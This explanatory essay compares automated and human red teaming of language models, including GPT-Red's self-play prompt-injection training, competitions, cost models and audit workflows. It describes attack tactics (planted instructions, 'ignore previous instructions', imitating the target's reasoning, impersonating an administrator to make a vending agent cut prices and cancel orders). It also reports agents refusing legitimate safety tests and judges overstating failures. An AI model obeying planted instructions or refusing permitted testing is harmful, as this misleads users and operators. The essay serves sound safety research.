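| Misusing tools | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Giving misleading reasoning | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 47 |

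Giving both sides the same number of queries should favor people, who can think as long as they like between attempts, so the program's lead of almost four to one is notable. But the program could use up to 1,000 prompts, and three people would each have to write more than 300 to match that. If the experts ran out of time first, the budgets were not equal in practice.

A bigger problem is that the same team built the program, chose the six categories and designed the automatic detector that the program uses to decide which prompts to keep. AdvPrompter was built to make models agree to harmful requests, not to make them underperform on purpose. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one example, the target made up realistic personal details, and the team counted this as data exfiltration although the details may not have belonged to anyone. In another, the target discussed behaving differently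 when nobody was watching. Wei and colleagues say they don't infer hidden intent from a single transcript, but they still classify the behaviour as "deceptive alignment".

The program also relied on human work. Its seeds came from vulnerability databases and published research, and experts checked its findings. Without the seeds, the program found 28 failures instead of 47. That is still more than twice the experts' total, so the seeds account for only part of its lead. The result is moderately good evidence that a program can find more failures than a few experts when the team has decided in advance what to look for. It provides little evidence about jailbreaks, since most of the categories don't involve requests that the target should refuse.

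### GPT-Red and training by self-play

In Nasr and colleagues' study, experts chose and tuned an attack for each defence. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model to do more of that work. They started from a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 product.

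Earlier attackers mostly trained against fixed targets. In self-play, the attacker and several target models learn at the same time. Each training round has five steps.

1. The program picks a target, a task such as answering a question from a user's files, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result. It gives the attacker a goal, for instance to make the target send private data to an outside address.
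2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads what happened and revises it. It can do this many times, and the training ignores these drafts when it assigns rewards.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks give it a reward of 0 if it breaks the rules.
4. The target carries on with its task with the planted text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the target does what the attack was meant to make it do. The target earns one for resisting and completing its task. Both then learn from the result.

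As the targets learned to resist simple attacks, the attacker had to find better ones. Early in training, the attacker told the target to ignore its previous instructions. Later, it wrote text that imitated the target's reasoning, and the target followed this text as if it were its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 withstood only 5.2% of a test set of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, whose training included attacks from GPT-Red, withstood 95.9%.

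An attacker trained against one target tended to use only a few tricks, the same collapse that made Perez and colleagues' attacker repeat one word. Wallace and colleagues reduced the problem by training the attacker against many targets with different strengths. Attacks that worked on one target often failed on the others, so the attacker had to look for each target's weaknesses.

### What people designed for GPT-Red

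GPT-Red wrote its own attacks, but people decided which text an outsider could realistically change, what the attacker should try to achieve and what counted as cheating. For example, GPT-Red may replace one search result but may not change how the search tool works. To avoid inventing every scenario, the team converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its products. A program can interrupt such a task when the target opens a web page or an email, and let the attacker edit part of the text.

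The checks combine ordinary programs with language models. They may reject an attack that is too long, for example, or that doesn't have the format of a real tool response. The researchers also inspected how well the checks worked, but some mistakes in the rules still got through. In one task, the target was not allowed to use Unicode symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The attack succeeded because the rule was badly worded, so developers don't need to fix the target in response.

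GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreak tasks, with two extra filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user. Burzyński and colleagues' rules had no such plausibility requirement.

### The 84% and the 13%

The comparison with people comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in text that an AI agent would read. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

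OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition and had GPT-Red write its own attacks on GPT-5.1. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison did not meet several conditions for fairness.

The clearest difference is whether failed drafts count against the attacker. GPT-Red could test and revise an attack before submitting it, and only the final version had to succeed. People could also look at the agent's response before asking for a verdict, but the competition's main success rates count every attempt. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging.

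It isn't clear which of these methods produced the 13%. It can't be the competition's rate per attempt for GPT-5.1, because no model's rate was above 8.5%. It is close to the share of submissions that succeeded, but that figure covers all 13 models, so the match may be a coincidence. The announcement describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, while the paper reports an average success rate.

The difference matters because the participants did much better as a group than individually. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark contains 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for any combination of model and scenario. People must have succeeded in at least 298 combinations, more than half of the 533 possible with 13 models and 41 scenarios. Unless GPT-5.1 was much harder to attack than the other models, the 13% describes a typical human attack, and OpenAI compared it with the best attack GPT-Red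 could produce after many drafts. A fairer test would use the best attack that people found in each scenario after a similar number of attempts.

GPT-Red probably also had better feedback. In training, it often saw all of the target's actions, the probabilities of the target's tokens, and verdicts from judge models, and it could write a script to test many versions of an attack at once. Participants used a web page and didn't know which model they were attacking. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, so GPT-5.1 or a close relative was probably familiar to it. However, the competition switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and if OpenAI left it on for GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.1 may have been harder to fool.

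The same experiment also tested GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training. It did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks. Its success rate rose considerably when it could query the target, but GPT-Red's was still higher, so repeated access accounts for part of the 71-point gap and training for another part. It is perhaps more surprising that an ordinary model matched people without seeing the target's responses, if the human figure really comes from people who could see them.

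Wallace and colleagues write that the result "does not imply that GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not explore.

They also replayed the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, and all of them failed. The grader recorded one success, but a person found that it was a mistake. GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of its own attempts on the same model. The human attacks were written for older models, while GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show that people can no longer break it. Nasr and colleagues had criticised fixed attacks for this weakness, and a new human competition would be a better test.

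GPT-Red has also worked outside these scenarios. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. No humans competed in the test, so it shows that the attacks can work on a real system but not that a person would have failed.

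### Why a prompt injection is not a jailbreak

GPT-Red's 84% success rate is for prompt injection. Most injections in the competition aimed to make the agent take a forbidden action, such as marking an important email as read, and a simple program can detect that action in the agent's log. Reinforcement learning benefits from such a clear signal, which jailbreaks seldom provide.

The defences differ too. A model can resist injections by ignoring every instruction from an untrusted source, even harmless ones. It can't do the same with users' requests, because it is meant to follow them. It has to identify which requests are harmful, and the same question may be fine from one user and dangerous from another. A model could therefore become very resistant to GPT-Red's injections and still answer a well-disguised request for weapons advice.

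Readability also has a different purpose in prompt injection, where the injected instruction needs to pass for part of a search result, receipt or error message. It may look odd to a person and still work on the agent. GPT-Red's better attacks often mixed realistic content with made-up system notes. They are readable enough for a developer to study, but they aren't ordinary user prompts.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that people were furthest ahead of automated attackers on the first two. A current comparison on multi-turn jailbreaks would therefore be a harder test of whether programs can replace people.

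### What people and programs each miss

Programs have a clear advantage when success is easy to check and the search is long. Two Crucible challenges were solved only by users who automated their attacks, probably because few people would try hundreds of small changes by hand. A program also searches categories that people neglect, if someone has listed them. Wei and colleagues' program, which had to cover all six categories, found five cases of misleading reasoning, while their experts found none.

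AutoRISE and GPT-Red may miss gaps in the list because both work within limits that someone else has set. AutoRISE is given eight categories, and GPT-Red is given an insertion point and a goal. Chouldechova and colleagues still regard manual testing as critical for finding new routes of attack. Li and colleagues also found that harassment and bullying were harder for automated attacks than for people, so programs can miss failures even in listed categories.

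It is harder to tell whether programs invent new tactics. When OpenAI published Beutel and colleagues' method in 2024, it said that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red's imitation of the target's reasoning is better evidence of invention, because Wallace and colleagues knew of no earlier example when GPT-Red found it. But another group of researchers discovered the same attack at about the same time, so people could find it too.

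Success rates don't measure how many failures each side found that the other missed. The 12 failures the experts found in GPT-OSS-20B could all be among the program's 47, or they could all be new, which would lengthen the program's list by about a quarter. To decide whether to keep human attackers, a developer would need to compare the two lists failure by failure, counting two prompts as one failure if the same repair fixes both.

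## Does automated red teaming scale?

Some automated attackers now find more failures than people do, but the usual reason for automating is still that manual testing is slow and expensive. The argument that automated testing scales has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Programs can generate attack prompts at little cost.
2. The prompts represent real misuse.
3. Programs can judge whether the prompts succeeded.
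4. Human work does not grow with the number of prompts.
5. Therefore, developers can test far more without employing many more people.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A million prompts that nobody would ever send reveal little about a model's safety, and if people have to judge every reply, their work still grows with the number of prompts.

### Cheap prompts, real misuse and automatic judges

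There is good evidence that automated attackers can produce prompts quickly and cheaply. AdvPrompter's attacker wrote a suffix in a second or two, and AutoRISE spent between 7 and 29 cents on model calls per successful prompt. The higher price was for stronger targets, so costs may rise as models improve. Attacks also go out of date. X-Teaming, an automated attack that works through conversation, originally succeeded more than 96% of the time on leading models, but *EvoFlint* (2026) reports an average of 44.0% for it. Differences in requests or judges could explain part of the drop. Even at ten times AutoRISE's higher price, a successful prompt would cost about as much as two minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. Training an attacker like GPT-Red costs far more, but a team that can use an existing attacker avoids that expense.

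Showing that the prompts represent real misuse is harder. Readable prompts resemble what people type, and criminals can run the same programs as developers, so an automated attack is itself a realistic threat. But a generated prompt can be no more relevant than the request it starts from. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published jailbreak evaluation and compared them with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Generating variations on those last two would only add irrelevant tests.

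The tactics may be unrepresentative too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. The paper chose these jailbreaks for breadth, so the share of ciphers among real attacks may be quite different, but skilled attackers evidently give up readability when it suits them. A defender of automation can reply that all 28 are templates, which a program can apply to any request without a language model, so testing with a jailbreak takes almost no effort once a person has found it. This reply is fair for known kinds of misuse, but someone still has to find new templates.

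*When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out that people often can't review all the replies a large test produces, so researchers use judge models instead. This practical need isn't evidence that the models' verdicts are right, and when attacks rarely succeed, even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the successes it reports.

Adding judges doesn't help when they share the same errors. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software bugs in which several AI agents tried to refute each proposed finding. It documents three cases in which the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong finding. Once, they all rejected a real vulnerability, and only the person running the project caught the mistake. Software bugs are usually easier to verify than harmful advice, so there is little reason to expect unanimous judges to be more reliable in red teaming. Human checking is a better safeguard,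 and whether human work grows with the number of prompts depends on how much checking a team needs.

### How many hours the checking takes

A simple model of the human work is

hours = fixed work + findings × share checked × time per check.

The table assumes that a program has produced 10,000 findings, which are replies the judge has flagged as failures, and that one reader needs five minutes to check each. It leaves out fixed work, such as writing the attacker's instructions and the judge's rules.

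| What people check | Findings checked | Readers per finding | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1 | 833 |
| Everything, with a majority vote | 10,000 | 3 | 2,500 |
| A random sample | 200 | 3 | 50 |
| Five findings from each of 100 groups of similar findings | 500 | 1 | 42 |

In the third row, the share checked is 2% and each check takes 15 minutes, because three people spend five minutes each. If they confirm 160 of the 200 findings, an estimated 80% of all the findings are real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. The developer can then estimate that the program found roughly 7,400 to 8,500 real failures. The same 50 hours would give almost the same precision for a million findings, because precision depends mainly on how many findings people check.

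The human work needed to estimate a success rate therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of prompts. But about 2,000 of the 10,000 findings are probably false, and the developer can identify only the 40 that readers rejected in the sample. If the developer trains the model on all the findings to repair it, the false ones can teach it to refuse harmless questions like the one from AutoRed's dog owner.

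Grouping similar findings, as in the last row, is a reasonable compromise because the work then grows with the number of groups instead of the number of findings. But a program has to sort the findings correctly, and five good examples don't guarantee that the rest of a group is good. Wei and colleagues use a related method, a stratified sample, in which experts check some findings from each part of the results. A plain random sample of 200 might miss a rare but serious kind of failure.

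Five minutes is also an assumption, and probably too low for difficult subjects. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that people need more knowledge to judge how risky a reply is as models become more capable. If three chemists each needed half an hour per reply, a sample of 200 would take 300 hours, and it might be hard to find three suitable chemists. Each new version of the target also needs a new sample. A company that updates its model every month and has three people spend five minutes each on 200 findings per update would need 600 hours a year. None of these totals includes looking for successes that the judge missed.

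### Attacks, failures, domains and repairs

"Scaling" can refer to growth in four different things, and programs increase some of them much more easily than others.

The number of successful attacks is the easiest measure to increase. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes a program for testing AI agents, found that successes rose steadily as the program generated more samples. After 1,500 samples, what the paper calls the feasibility rate was 20.1% for attacks that came from the agent's surroundings and 46.1% for those that came from its internal state. Any attack that keeps working at about the same rate would produce a steady rise, so the paper also measures how many combinations of risk and strategy the program has covered. Coverage must eventually level off because the number of combinations is finite, while the count of successes can keep rising with more computing.

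The number of distinct failures grows more slowly because programs repeat themselves. *EvoFlint* warns that choosing attacks only by their success rate produces "fifty variants of the same trick", and it keeps an archive of different kinds of failure to prevent this. Repetition greatly reduces how many failures a large test can find. Suppose a target has 50 distinct failures and each successful attack exposes one at random. Then 100 successes would expose about 43 failures, and 500 would expose nearly all of them. But if one failure accounted for 90% of the successes and the other 49 shared the rest equally, 100 successes would expose only about 10, and 500 about 32.

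Training can make the repetition worse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tries to reproduce an earlier result by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which an attacker's prompts became less varied as the attacker and its target trained against each other. The paper raises the concern that a target that keeps facing similar attacks has fewer kinds of failure to learn from, and that its success at resisting them could then look like general robustness.

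Extending a test to new domains is harder still. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker to pursue any goal, but it succeeded far less often on new kinds of goals than on familiar ones. Each new domain also requires a fixed amount of work, and often a new group of experts, no matter how good the attacker is.

*Repairs* can scale with little human work if a program can check the result. GPT-Red's self-play worked this way, and Wallace and colleagues report that its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. When a failure is less clear-cut than a prompt injection, someone has to decide what the model should have done. Ahmad and colleagues describe sorting examples after a test by whether an existing policy covers them. If none does, the team has to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model. One such decision may settle thousands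 of findings, so this work grows with the number of new questions rather than the number of attacks.

### One operator and 674 attacks

A case study from May 2026 shows that one person can run a large test quickly. Dreadnode, the security company behind Crucible, built an agent that sets up and runs attacks from a plain-language description. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) says that testers otherwise spend weeks assembling attacks and scoring programs from software libraries. The agent can choose from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring programs.

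The target was Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. One operator described the objectives and wrote no code, and the agent worked through 68 goals from prepared datasets. It used three attack methods: TAP, a related search called Graph of Attacks, and Crescendo, which leads the target towards a harmful request over several turns. It combined these with five treatments of the prompt, including role-play, encoding and no change. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 tries.

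The paper reports a success rate of 85%, but its own breakdown suggests a lower one. The judge classed 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% corresponds to the 573 "findings" that the platform recorded. Of these, 421 were of medium severity or higher, which matches the total number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152, all of low severity, were therefore probably refusals that the judge had scored slightly above zero. Without them, the success rate is 62.5%.

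By the cost model, one person spending five minutes on each finding would need about 48 hours to check all 573, and more than 19 hours to check the 232 that the platform rated critical. An operator who spent the full three hours reading would have had 19 seconds per finding. The agent saved time on setting up and running the test, but carefully checking the results would have taken many times longer than the test.

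Dheekonda and colleagues recognise the need for this check. They write that automatic judges can invent problems or overstate their severity, and their platform lets an operator reclassify any finding and then recalculates the totals. They also say that a full assessment would take days instead of hours, that no fixed collection of attacks can be complete, and that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The study didn't time a human team on the same goals, so the reduction from weeks to hours is based on the company's experience with its own product.

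The choice of models also limits what the result shows. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that success on a mid-size open model from 2025 is weak evidence about current frontier systems. One model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that agents built on more strictly trained models sometimes refuse to set up legitimate tests, especially for self-harm or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Agents may therefore be least useful in some of the areas where a failure would do the most damage. He also said that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and testing where there is little record of earlier attacks.

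Readable attacks did well in this case. Role-play and a related persona trick worked on all goals by the paper's count. Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, had the lowest success rate at 75%. If these rates include the low-severity findings, they are all somewhat too high.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Dreadnode's judge gave the top score of 1.0 both to a reply with detailed instructions for self-harm and to a software engineer job description that used gendered language. The score measures how fully the target complied, and the platform combines it with the category of the goal to set the severity. It rated the self-harm instructions critical and the job description high. Someone had to decide that biased wording belongs one step below potentially lethal advice, and another company might reasonably rank it much lower or not count it at all.

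Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that such judgements are central to red teaming and that automation should support the people who make them. They want tools that develop red-teamers' skills, leave them real influence over the work, and let them adapt tests to a particular community or product. For example, a program could produce variations on an expert's prompt, or blur a disturbing image while leaving it recognisable.

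Their main evidence comes from content moderation on social media. Platforms automated it partly to cut costs and handle more posts. Zhang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this made moderation more effective, and that moderators came under pressure to work faster without better support. Moderation programs also removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. When the programs flagged harmless posts, moderators had more to review and less time for the dangerous ones.

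The comparison is useful, but the two kinds of error have different consequences. A moderation error affects a particular person, whose post disappears or who suffers abuse, so a good average doesn't excuse it. A false finding in a red-teaming test mostly wastes a developer's time, and checking a sample is enough to correct the overall rate. The comparison fits better at the repair stage, where false findings can affect users too. The Myanmar example also has a close equivalent in red teaming, since a judge that misinterprets local slang will pass a reply that local people would recognise as incitement.

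People may also notice problems that no rule covers yet. Ahmad and colleagues report that external testers of GPT-4o's voice mode heard the model unintentionally imitate the user's own voice. A judge model that checks replies only for weapons advice or insults would not have flagged a polite answer in the wrong voice. An automated test can look for this problem once somebody has described it, and OpenAI later built such evaluations.

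Supporters of automation have a good moral argument as well as an economic one. Manual red-teamers have to invent abuse and read the results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this work can cause distress and fatigue, and that the burden may fall unequally on marginalised workers. Ahmad and colleagues expect automated methods to reduce the time people spend on undesirable content. Programs can also try combinations of language, topic and tactic that no human team would have time for.

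Both benefits are real, but automation reduces the writing people have to do more than the reading. When people attack a model by hand, most of their attempts fail, and the resulting refusals are rarely upsetting to read. Someone who checks an automated test's findings sees only the replies that the judge flagged as harmful. A team that checked all 10,000 findings in the earlier example would spend 833 hours on such replies. Checking only a sample reduces this exposure as much as it reduces the cost. It also makes sense to have a program handle the obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones to people, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for moderation, provided that people sometimes check the supposedly obvious cases too.

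### Automated, assisted and reserved tasks

In September 2026, Park, Barreto and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, eBay and other institutions proposed a more detailed division of labour. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) sorts audit tasks into three classes. An agent performs *automated* tasks without a person reviewing each output. In *assisted* tasks (the paper calls them "augmented"), the agent makes a proposal and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Only people perform *reserved* tasks.

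| Task | Class | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | Assisted | An agent suggests prompts; the auditor picks, edits or ignores them |
| Read replies and decide how to continue | Reserved | The auditor |
| Identify failures | Assisted | An agent flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Write the report | Assisted | An agent drafts it; the auditor revises and submits it |
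| Combine findings from many audits | Automated | An agent groups them by tactic, failure and product |
| Decide which findings matter | Reserved | The staff responsible for the product |

Park and colleagues based the division on earlier research and on 15 consultations with three practitioners in online retail, and they say that other divisions are possible. They tested it with 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes attacking a shopping assistant without help and 12 minutes with the agents, in varying order. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with the agents. In about 14 hours per condition, the students reported 11 successes without help and 51 with the agents, or one every 77 minutes compared with one every 17.

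These successes are hard to interpret because the students judged for themselves whether an attack had worked, and in the assisted condition they did so after an agent had given its assessment. That agent flagged a possible failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, which several students thought was far too many. Even the prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted condition, at 12.9% compared with 4.4% without help. The students may have learned from the agent's suggestions, or they may have judged the replies less strictly. Park and colleagues recommend having experts rejudge the conversations without knowing which condition each came from.

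The agents helped students try more tactics, an average of 3.3 each instead of 2.5. Without help, the students as a group had already used every tactic on the researchers' list and reported every type of failure, so the agents didn't extend what the group covered. They did spread known tactics to more people, which is useful for beginners. A few students also said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

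The study's most worrying result is that students rarely changed the agent's work on tasks where they were supposed to have the final say. They entered the same type of failure as the agent in 96% of the exchanges it had flagged, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One said that they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". These were students in a classroom exercise with a time limit, and professionals with more at stake might be more careful. But a company could appear to satisfy the cost model in the same way while getting little from it. If reviewers just accept the agent's verdict, each check takes only a few seconds and no longer gives an independent estimate of the agent's errors. Having people judge a sample before they see the agent's opinion would avoid this, but the checks would take longer.

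Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. This is a promising way to save labour, because a person has to understand a failure only once, and a program can then test every new version for it. New attacks are still needed, since a model may learn to refuse one conversation and still fail in a slightly different one. The practitioners also wanted to know how recent the agents' tactics were and how reliable their verdicts were. One described the job as managing "the red teaming agents". That human work recurs, and counting prompts or findings doesn't measure it.

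### Why companies still recruit testers

Developers with access to very capable automated attackers still seek human red teamers. In July 2026, Microsoft presented its External Red Team Alliance. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the alliance as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks. Including regional experts is one way to address the problem of local knowledge that Zhang and colleagues raise.

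Gray Swan, a company that tests models for several frontier developers, opened its largest contest in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that participants compete for $300,000 by attacking AI agents with prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the prizes. The rules require a human participant to direct each agent in the test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

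Developers also use people to test defences. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes filters against jailbreaks, human red-teamers received eight harmful queries and had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. People attacked and a program judged, which is nearly the reverse of what Park and colleagues propose. This arrangement suits a test in which the harmful queries are fixed in advance and the developers don't know how someone might get past the filter.

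The sponsors of Gray Swan's contest are paying people to do the task on which GPT-Red had its best results against human attackers. They presumably expect to learn something they haven't learned from their own programs. Recruitment by itself doesn't prove that people are necessary, though, because a contest also brings publicity and new attacks to train on, and companies may want outsiders' approval as much as their findings.

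Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The most successful participant on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Gray Swan has added permanent challenges for beginners and training certificates, and it invites the best participants to work on real tests. If programs take over the simple attacks that newcomers used to practise on, companies will have to pay for more of this training themselves, and a cost model should count it as fixed work.
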